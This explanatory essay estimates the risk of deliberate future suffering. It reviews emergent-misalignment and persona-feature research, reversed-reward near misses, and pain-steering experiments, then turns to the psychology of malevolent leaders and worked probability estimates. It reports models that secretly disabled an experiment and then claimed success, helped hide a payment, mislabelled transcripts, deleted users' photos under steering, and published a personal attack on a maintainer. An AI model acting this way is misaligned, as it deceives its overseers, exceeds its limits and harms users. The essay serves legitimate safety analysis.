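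*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that initially cooperative models became opportunistic after reinforcement learning (training by reward) alongside other agents, and could exploit even advanced commercial models. This shows that training can override a model's cooperative habits, but we would expect exploitation from any agent that pursues only reward. Such an agent would treat its partner well if doing so earned more reward.

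The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested whether training a model on games with a fixed total to divide makes it spiteful elsewhere too, which would be more worrying. It had not published the results when it reviewed its work for 2025. A positive result would be much stronger evidence of spite than exploitation within a game, because the model would be harming others where it had nothing to gain.

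Macé and colleagues suggest precautions such as scoring agents on their absolute performance, rewarding them for helping others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They focus on preferences because an agent will usually try to keep the ones it has, so a less spiteful system might stay that way even if developers failed to control its other goals. But they are not confident that this would work, because what a system learns early in training may have no predictable effect on its final goals. A system that others see as less spiteful might also get worse deals from them, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

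### Villains learned from human text

Human writing includes the words of many people who want others to suffer, and a model that learns to imitate it can produce similar words. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, threatened and insulted some of its users, which DiGiovanni cites as a possible case of a system imitating human vengefulness. We can't tell from the transcripts which part of the training was responsible, so later experiments in which researchers caused such behavior themselves are more informative.

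In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

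The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code rather than the code itself.

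Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models fine-tuned on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. To find out why, they separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns, or "features", and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning.

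The "toxic persona" feature, which had the strongest effect on misalignment, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Some models trained to reason in writing before answering mentioned having a "bad boy persona".

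Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it reads. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and these characters have other bad habits too. This is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the same training also weakens some other features, and that restoring them can make a model behave well again.

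### How well the persona explanation holds up

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the explanation on four openly available models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, they gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. Strengthening one feature in one of the models trained on good advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

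Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text plays an important part, but their results don't show which.

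Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model process the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as the words of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking the pattern that distinguished the reckless speaker throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the character was already available, though it comes from a single model of moderate size, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

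One of Nadaf's results doesn't fit the idea that apparent intention makes the difference. In his own experiments with insecure code, models trained on code without an innocent explanation gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8% of the time. The first training step had a slightly larger internal effect with the malicious version, as the theory predicts, but that version didn't lead to more misaligned answers.

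The effect also varies greatly between models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one large model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, dangerous advice and hostility to humanity. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, they scored the change as

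(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5, or half of the possible increase. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging. But the lowest score may partly reflect the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

### Do malicious answers show a stable goal?

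Someone who reads that a model wants to enslave humanity may picture an agent with a plan. But most answers from these models are still not misaligned, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. A person who argued for human extinction when asked about world government and then gave sensible advice about hangovers would not seem very committed to the cause. (An agent hiding its goal might behave well most of the time too, but then it would be odd to announce the goal whenever someone asked.)

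The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

"Misaligned" covers more than a wish for suffering. Wang and colleagues count any answer that promotes something illegal or unethical as misaligned, so advice to counterfeit money qualifies even if the model shows no interest in hurting anyone. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that caused misalignment related to power and control. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, deception increased in every model, and models with the same overall misalignment rate often differed sharply in what they did wrong.

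However, fixing the answers may not remove the tendency. When Nadaf edited the misaligned models after training to remove the harmful pattern, the tendency stayed, and in the clearest case the pattern formed again. Domingues and colleagues mention research in which a treated model passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

A role can also be dangerous without being a goal. If an AI agent with access to weapons consistently played a torturer for a year, its victims would suffer even if it was only acting. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers malicious personas an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks. The experiments show that cruel characters are easy to elicit, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would stick to one through a long task, give up other rewards to cause suffering, or refuse a painless substitute.

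### Reversed rewards and near misses

A programming error can turn a good goal into its opposite. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. Its English stayed fluent, so it was competently producing what its designers had tried to prevent.

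DiGiovanni treats this as a harmless example of a *near miss*, in which an attempt to give an AI good values almost succeeds. Such a failure could be worse than a complete one. Suppose an agent gives suffering a weight *w* when it compares outcomes. A compassionate agent has a negative weight, such as −1, and an indifferent agent has a weight of zero. Reversing the sign of *w* makes the compassionate agent seek suffering, because −1 becomes +1, but has no effect on the indifferent agent. The counting argument, that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, is therefore little reassurance once designers have deliberately made suffering matter to a system.

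An AI system could also be wrong about what suffering or happiness is. DiGiovanni describes an AI that cares about sentient minds but has a flawed idea of happiness, and so fills the universe with minds that suffer. Such an AI might, for example, learn to recognise happiness by smiles and create billions of minds that smile constantly while in agony. DiGiovanni counts this as intentional. Unlike the reversed system, though, this one does not want suffering as an end. By the test of failure, the agony is a side effect, because the system would meet its goal just as well if the smiling minds felt wonderful.

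Brian Tomasik has argued that a slightly misaligned AI could cause far more suffering than one that ignores human values. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips may have some use for suffering minds, but one that values sentient life will create as many minds as it can. If it gets something important about those minds wrong, the mistake affects all of them. Tomasik concludes that work to bring an AI closer to our values can sometimes make the future worse by those same values.

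The table illustrates his point with invented numbers. It assumes no suffering from success, 1 unit from an indifferent failure and 1,000 units from a near miss.

| Quality of alignment work | Success | Indifferent failure | Near miss | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Good | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 5.4 |
| Excellent | 95% | 4.95% | 0.05% | 0.55 |

Moving from poor to good work makes success six times as likely but almost triples the expected suffering. Excellent work reduces expected suffering to below its level under poor work. The argument depends on whether near misses become more common as the work improves, and nobody has measured this. It also considers only suffering, so someone who cares about human survival might still strongly prefer good work to poor work.

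Developers would probably soon notice an AI that did the complete opposite of what they wanted, and no company would release a model that gives the worst possible answer to every question. But Ziegler and colleagues discovered their bug only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran. This did no harm because their model could only write text. A much more capable system might do damage before its developers noticed, or hide the problem by behaving well until it was free to act.

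The objection is weaker for partial errors. A system could be helpful in every test and still have the wrong attitude to some kind of mind that does not exist yet, such as simulated animals. Developers could not notice this mistake if it had no effect on anything they observed. Partial errors seem more plausible than a complete sign error, but many would lead to indifference or confusion rather than a wish for suffering.

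The persona experiments give some indirect support to the idea that good and bad behaviour can lie close together inside a model. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening one feature of a well-behaved model produced grandiose talk of ruling the world, while weakening the same feature in misaligned models cut their misaligned answers to about 1%. A model that can recognise cruelty well enough to avoid it also has much of what it needs to imitate it. But Vetter and colleagues strengthened the feature deliberately, so their results don't show how often training would do so by accident.

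### Attempts to measure cruelty directly

Psychologists' money games and shock experiments would be easy to adapt for language models, and researchers have begun to run similar experiments. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a player divides 30 points between himself and someone else while a language model observes. The model can spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the player's earnings to zero. According to the title, the models "prioritise emotion over cost" when they enforce fairness. This resembles human retribution, and a model could have learned it from human text. But taking away an unfair player's points could be an attempt to teach him to divide them fairly, which doesn't require him to suffer.

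Other researchers use questionnaires. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied 318 people and found that taking pleasure in others' pain was central to the connection between Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They then fine-tuned language models on items from personality questionnaires. As few as 36 items shifted the models' answers towards those of antisocial people, including on tasks outside the training. This shows that a little training can bring out a dark persona, but it doesn't measure how cruel ordinary models are. Researchers using a questionnaire can also misclassify a careless person as a sadist, and presumably they can make the same error with a model that is playing a part.

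In people, dark traits such as spite, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. A reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggested that the same might be true of AI systems. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) suggests otherwise. It strengthened features linked to dark traits inside language models, then ran several tests, including 12 questions about enjoying others' suffering and a set of invented situations. It found that a model could become more exploitative without becoming more deceptive. If this holds more widely, a model that passes tests for lying could still be cruel.

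*The Pain Axis* (2026) comes closest to measuring a willingness to do harm. It gave Qwen 2.5 32B, a fairly old model, a series of choices between two actions. In some conditions, the experimenters altered the model's internal activity by adding a pattern linked to pain, fear or sadness, or a random pattern for comparison. The table shows how often the model chose the first action.

| Choice | Nothing added | Random | Sadness | Pain |
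|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights instead of doing nothing | 0% | 21% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights instead of doing nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Make its next answer worse instead of doing nothing | 0% | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| End the conversation instead of continuing | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

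A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, so deleting them destroys it. Without the pain pattern, the model never chose to harm the user or another model. This is reassuring, but it comes from one model in a few artificial situations. With the pain pattern added, the model became very destructive, but it was as likely to destroy itself as the user's photos. This looks more like a general push towards destruction than a wish to hurt someone. The effect also wasn't always specific to pain. In a larger version of the model, sadness led to slightly more deletion of photos (54%) than pain did (51%).

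What the model expects to get from the harmful choice also matters. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used a similar test in which one button relieves the model's pain but permanently deletes the user's poems and photos of their children, while the other does nothing. A model that presses the first button may be willing to hurt the user, but it would presumably prefer a button that relieved its pain without deleting anything, so the loss is a side effect. The models also did not report the pain states that the experimenters had injected, so it is doubtful whether "relief" meant anything to them.

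A better test would let a model give up something it normally pursues in order to hurt a character who has done nothing wrong. Researchers could also offer it the same result without the suffering, and check whether its choices stay the same in different settings. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes a broader programme of this kind for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The programme would identify the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks, then measure them in current models.

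### What current models do when they misbehave

The failures that developers report in current models usually have more ordinary motives than a desire for suffering. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for harmful behaviour in simulated companies. In one case, a model objected to an experiment, secretly disabled part of it and reported that everything had gone well. In another, a model helped a company's founder hide a payment from investors. Others mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next or went beyond their instructions to prevent something they thought was wrong.

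In at least one real incident, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, to make him change his mind. The agent deliberately harmed a particular person, but it would presumably have had no reason to attack him if he had accepted its code.

The table gives the most plausible role of the harm in each kind of behaviour. These are judgements based on what the models did, since nobody can read their motives directly.

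| Behaviour | Likely role of the harm |
|---|---|
| Secretly disabling an experiment | Side effect of protecting something the model valued |
| Helping to hide a payment | Side effect of following instructions |
| Attacking a volunteer's reputation | Means of changing his decision |
| Exploiting partners in games | Side effect of winning points |
| Punishing unfair players | Means, or possibly an end on condition of unfairness |
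| Malicious answers after fine-tuning | Sometimes an end for the character, but not clearly a lasting goal |
| Destructive choices with "pain" added | Unclear |

The best candidates for AI systems that seek harm as an end come from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the model. In unmodified models, Lynch and colleagues found failures that look more like an employee covering up for the boss or thinking the rules don't apply to a good cause. But their scenarios gave each model something to protect or a request to follow, so even a model that enjoyed causing harm would have had another apparent reason for what it did.

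## Estimating the risk from a rare motive

A single agent with enough power could cause an s-risk, so an estimate of the risk needs the share of cruel people among those who gain power, which may be very different from their share of the population. Suppose one person in a thousand would torture others for pleasure if nobody could stop them. A country that chose its ruler by lottery would have a one in a thousand chance of getting such a person. The chance is probably much higher if power goes to whoever is readiest to betray and murder rivals, since most people would not enter that contest. Careful vetting could bring it below one in a thousand.

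### Malevolent leaders and the Dark Tetrad

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel people often rise to power and could do lasting harm with it. They define malevolent people as those who clearly have very high levels of at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits: sadism, Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own advantage), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness and recklessness). Most people have these traits to some degree; many flatter their bosses or enjoy a rival politician's blunders, but few would kill a friend to make their own position safer.

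The main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stories of the cruelty they ordered or enjoyed are better evidence of sadism than death tolls are. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered that men who plotted to kill him in 1944 be hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler watched the film over and over.

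Althaus and Baumann accept that a leader's personality may not explain the harm done under his rule. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did a lot of damage, and the chaos that lets a cruel man take over can also lead to atrocities without him. Power may corrupt people who were decent when they gained it. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev did much less harm than Stalin while broadly sharing his ideology, which suggests that the leader matters, at least in a dictatorship.

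People who score high on one Dark Tetrad trait tend to score high on the others. Some psychologists attribute this to a general "Dark Factor", a tendency to pursue one's own interests even when this harms others. The correlation matters because sadism alone seems unlikely to help anyone gain power, and might put off allies. DiGiovanni points out that if sadists also tend to be manipulative and ambitious, more of them will gain power.

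The correlation also makes it easy to overestimate how many leaders want suffering. A narcissistic leader may want only admiration, and a Machiavellian one may hurt people only when it is useful. Psychopathy can be a handicap, since it often includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are cruel and manipulative but can control their impulses. Such people are hard to study because psychologists find many of the psychopaths they study in prisons, and the most capable ones may never get caught.

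### Do dark traits help people gain power?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. The meta-analysis *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, though the relationship across 92 studies was weak. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes Credé as saying that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. In a summary of the work, Landay and Harms still find it worrying that organisations fail to screen out men with these tendencies. Women, by contrast, tend to be penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways.

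The results for narcissism are similar. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but that narcissism had no overall relationship with how well people led. Extraversion could explain their advantage, so groups may be choosing outgoing people, some of whom happen to be narcissists.

Other findings suggest that dark traits hold people back. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, totaling 43,907 people, and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with worse job performance. Employers who promote on merit should therefore promote fewer people with these traits.

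The clearest null result comes from two studies in *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020), in which Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured people's personalities before they started their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. This design is better than comparing leaders with other people at a single moment, when power may already have changed the leaders' personalities. Selfish and aggressive people had gained no more power than others. They tended to dominate people, which helped them, but they were also less generous and cooperative, which cancelled out the advantage. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to elections, though he expects disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too.

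Some evidence suggests that politicians have darker personalities. Candidates for German state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a short Dark Factor questionnaire, which uses a scale from 1 to 5 (Maier et al., 2022). Students differ from politicians in many other ways, so it is hard to tell from this comparison why the candidates scored higher. A meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) estimated the rate of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% in some professional groups, including managers and executives. These rates depend heavily on the test, however. With the stricter checklist that psychologists often use on prisoners, the general rate was only 1.2%.

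Newer research is much larger. PsyPost describes a meta-analysis of Machiavellian leaders that covers 510,925 people, but the analysis concentrates on matters such as how these leaders behave and how their followers fare. None of these studies measures how often sadists become dictators.

Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success in gaining power could make extreme levels of the trait much more common among the most powerful people. Suppose that both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1. The most successful one in a million people would then average only half a standard deviation above normal on the trait. But people in the top thousandth for the trait would be between four and five times as common in this group as in the population. With a correlation of 0.16, they would be about ten times as common. This assumes that the relationship found in ordinary careers also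 holds at the highest levels of power. It might be stronger in a revolution, where reluctance to kill is a disadvantage, and weaker in a stable democracy, where candidates need allies and face years of scrutiny.

### Who would try to control advanced AI

Some people who work on s-risks expect cruel people to be especially keen to control advanced AI. A very capable AI system could give its owner more power than any ruler has had, and Houston (2019) found that all four Dark Tetrad traits were associated with wanting power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. Men also dominate both politics and AI, and very high levels of dark traits are more common among men. A cruel person who doesn't run an AI company might still get the system through spying or hacking.

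A related argument is that cruel people would try harder to make their values permanent. A kind ruler might want to leave later generations free to change their minds, and a careless one might not think about it. If a cruel ruler had an AI system that kept pursuing his goals after his death, the suffering could continue indefinitely.

The pharaoh Akhenaten is an example of what such a system might change. He suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names meaning that they would last forever. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. But Akhenaten was a religious reformer, so his case also suggests that anyone certain of being right, not only cruel people, might want to control the distant future.

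The argument about who seeks control is more convincing, but it concerns who will try to gain it, not who will succeed. Ordinary security measures against theft and sabotage should stop many cruel people. Building or stealing an advanced AI system also takes skills and colleagues, and most sadists presumably have neither.

### A worked estimate

We can combine these considerations by multiplying four numbers:

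probability = *b* × *k* × *w* × *a*

Here *b* is the share of people with the motive, and *k* is how many times more common the motive is among the most powerful people. *w* is the probability that someone gains enough power to cause an s-risk, and *a* is the probability that a person with both the motive and the power acts on the motive at that scale. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

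| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Share of people with the motive (*b*) | 0.001 |
| Over-representation among the powerful (*k*) | 10 |
| Chance that someone gains enough power (*w*) | 0.05 |
| Chance of acting on the motive (*a*) | 0.1 |
| **Probability of a deliberate s-risk** | **0.00005** |

The result is 1 in 20,000. Together, the first two numbers imply a 1% chance that a person with this much power has the motive. If 20 people each held such power, the chance that at least one had the motive would be about 18%, but they might also be able to stop one another.

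Each number must be conditional on the earlier ones. For example, *a* applies only to sadists who could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, some of whom might be content with a few victims. It does not measure how often sadists in general hurt people. Similarly, *w* should be higher if cruel people are the ones who try hardest to gain absolute power.

Now compare an incidental s-risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a civilisation spreads widely through space, and a 10% chance that its industry or research then causes astronomical suffering as a by-product. The probability is

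0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

This route does not require anyone to hold unchecked power, so its first number can be much larger than *w*. With these figures, an incidental s-risk is 600 times as likely as a deliberate one. Deliberate s-risks therefore account for most of the expected suffering only if they would be more than 600 times as bad when they occurred.

The four numbers cover only people who want suffering as an end, so threats need a separate calculation.

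### How much worse deliberate suffering might be

A factor of 600 is large but may be possible. A company that runs suffering minds to do useful work has no reason to make them suffer more than the work requires, whereas someone who wants suffering could design minds to feel as much pain as possible.

Severity depends on how much of its resources an agent uses for minds that suffer and how much suffering each unit of those resources produces. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) calls something like the second factor "suffering density". The table compares three cases, again with invented numbers.

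| Case | Share of resources used for suffering minds | Suffering per unit of those resources | Severity compared with a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of industry | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler who wants as much suffering as possible | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ruler who is content with relatively few victims | 0.001% | 100 | 0.1 |

The ambitious ruler passes the threshold of 600, so deliberate suffering would make up most of the expected total. The easily satisfied ruler causes only a tenth as much suffering as the indifferent industry. The estimate depends on both how much suffering a cruel person would want and how intense it could be.

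No brain has ever existed for the purpose of feeling as much pain as possible, so we can't say whether such a mind would suffer twice as much as a tortured human or a million times as much. There is also no agreed way to compare one mind in agony with many mildly unhappy ones.

Someone who tortures for pleasure can watch only a limited number of victims. If Speer was right, one film of a few men's deaths was enough to entertain Hitler repeatedly. It is unclear whether a sadist would go to any trouble to create suffering he could never observe. Someone who thinks billions of people deserve to suffer is not limited in this way, because he does not need to watch, so a retributive ruler might cause more suffering than a sadistic one.

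### How far the answer moves

The share of people with the motive could easily be ten times higher or lower than the figure in the worked estimate. The laboratory studies don't settle whether one person in a hundred or one in ten thousand wants severe suffering for its own sake, so the table uses both as limits. It uses over-representation factors of 1 (which fits Anderson and colleagues' null result), 10 and 50. The other inputs are the same as in the worked estimate. Each cell gives the probability of a deliberate s-risk and, in brackets, how much worse than an incidental s-risk it would have to be to contribute as much expected suffering.

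| Share with the motive | No over-representation | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000005 (60,000) | 0.000005 (6,000) | 0.000025 (1,200) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000005 (6,000) | 0.00005 (600) | 0.00025 (120) |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00005 (600) | 0.0005 (60) | 0.0025 (12) |

Changing just two inputs changes the result by a factor of 5,000. The result in the bottom right corner requires half of the most powerful people to want suffering, which is implausible for elected leaders but less so for warlords.

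The wide range also makes the choice of summary number matter. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages can mislead when someone multiplies probabilities that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates was writing about out-of-control AI, but the table has the same problem. If all nine cells are equally likely, the median is 0.00005 and the average is about 0.00038, more than seven times as high. The bottom right cell accounts for almost three quarters of that average.

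The median shows what kind of world we probably live in. The average is the right figure for expected suffering, because most of the deliberate suffering would happen in the unlikely worlds with many cruel rulers. Using the average lowers the threshold from 600 to about 80.

Considering a different motive can change the estimate just as much. In Moshagen and colleagues' 2024 data set of more than 37,000 people, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some respondents were probably thinking of an abuser or a murderer, so this is not a measure of sadism. If 5% of people want extreme suffering for the guilty, and they are no more common among powerful people than in the general population, the probability is 0.00025 with the other inputs unchanged. This is five times the figure for sadists.

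Simple multiplication stops working when a motive is this common. If 17% of people have it and *k* is 10, the formula implies that 170% of powerful people do. If people with the motive are instead *L* times as likely as others to gain power, their share among the powerful is

*bL* / (*bL* + 1 − *b*)

This gives about 67% for a share of 17% and an *L* of 10. It gives 0.99% for the original share of 0.1%, so the simple method is accurate enough when the motive is rare.

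### Published estimates

Few people have estimated the probability of s-risks, and those who have often answer slightly different questions. DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks to be "much less likely" than human extinction, partly because there is no direct evidence of them. Neither he nor 80,000 Hours gives a percentage. In online discussions, some people say s-risks are about a tenth as likely as extinction, while others argue that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

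In an essay he first wrote in 2011 and last updated in 2019, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that, if humans or their descendants colonise space, this would cause more suffering than it reduces. Settlers might relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals, and people might not want to pay to help them. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of the energy from its star. A civilisation that captured more of that energy could run vastly more minds, and Tomasik expects some of them to suffer.

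Tomasik's 70% covers any net increase in suffering, however small, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an s-risk. It also leaves out happiness. One reader thought there was a 99% chance that colonisation would increase suffering, but only a 1% chance that it would create more suffering than happiness. People could therefore accept Tomasik's figure and still disagree about whether colonisation would create more suffering than happiness.

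There are many more estimates for extinction and other existential catastrophes, and they vary widely. Aird (2020) collected them in a database. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk over the next century at about 17%, while MacAskill put it at 1% for the twenty-first century. For AI alone, Ord's figure was about 10%, 200 times James Fodor's 0.05%. Aird warns that even the estimates that agree are not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called his own estimates "very made up".

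Because estimates of extinction risk differ so much, estimating s-risks as a tenth of extinction risk gives results from 0.1% to 1.7% with Ord's and MacAskill's figures. None of these estimates separates deliberate suffering from suffering as a by-product, so we can't use them to check whether the invented 0.00005 is roughly right.

### Common mistakes

A rare motive can still pose a risk worth taking seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that some probabilities may be too small to care about, since otherwise a stranger could talk us into anything by promising an infinite reward. But it argues that s-risks are not that unlikely, partly because they could happen in many separate ways. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%.

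This argument is weaker if the routes share a requirement. If they all depend on space settlement, and space settlement has a 30% chance of happening, their combined probability can't exceed 30% however many routes we list. Still, a risk of 1 in 20,000 is not obviously negligible. It is 50 times Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century, and governments already fund searches for asteroids.

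The opposite mistake is to overestimate how common cruel rulers are because they are memorable. To work out whether cruel people are over-represented among rulers, we also need to count the rulers who were not cruel, and a list of monstrous dictators leaves them out. Harm is also easier to cause than benefit, as Persson and Savulescu point out, so one cruel ruler can take up more of a history book than dozens of decent ones. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew as autocrats with more benevolent personalities.

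People can also count the same risk more than once. Suppose that 2% of people are sadists, 2% are psychopaths and half of each group belong to both. Then 3% of people are one or the other, not 4%. Historical cases overlap too. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are prominent both in lists of malevolent leaders and in lists of atrocities that researchers blame on fanaticism, so adding a risk from malevolence to a risk from fanaticism would count them twice. Althaus and Baumann note that dark traits make people more likely to adopt extreme ideologies, which increases the overlap. Survey results for leaders already include the effect of selection, so multiplying them by *k* would count that effect twice.

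### How trying to help could backfire

If powerful agents are very unlikely to create astronomical suffering on purpose, warning about the possibility might give someone the idea. Some people who work on s-risks take this worry seriously but don't know how large the effect is. Studying whether sadism and similar traits became more common after they became well known could help them find out. Publicity could also reduce the risk by persuading people that cruelty is horrible or by making voters and employers more careful. Discussing why a motive is dangerous seems less risky than giving detailed instructions for acting on it.

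Attempts to keep cruel people out of power could also help cruel rulers stay in power. Althaus and Baumann want tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, since a clever psychopath can easily lie on a questionnaire. But they warn that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. If genetic technology made it possible to choose children's personalities, a regime might also try to remove rebelliousness by labeling it "antisocial tendencies".

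Measures against cruelty might also weaken motives that protect people. Someone willing to frustrate a bully's plans, even when they lose something by doing so, is harder to exploit. If a programme to reduce sadism made everyone less willing to resist, aggressive agents could gain influence over the rest.

In the worked estimate, even a very small side effect of this kind could matter. A programme that halved the number of cruel people who reach power would lower the probability of a deliberate s-risk by 0.000025. If it also made incidental s-risks a thousandth more likely, it would raise their probability by 0.00003. The programme would then do net harm if both kinds of s-risk were equally bad, but if deliberate s-risks were ten times worse, it would prevent about eight times as much expected suffering as it caused.
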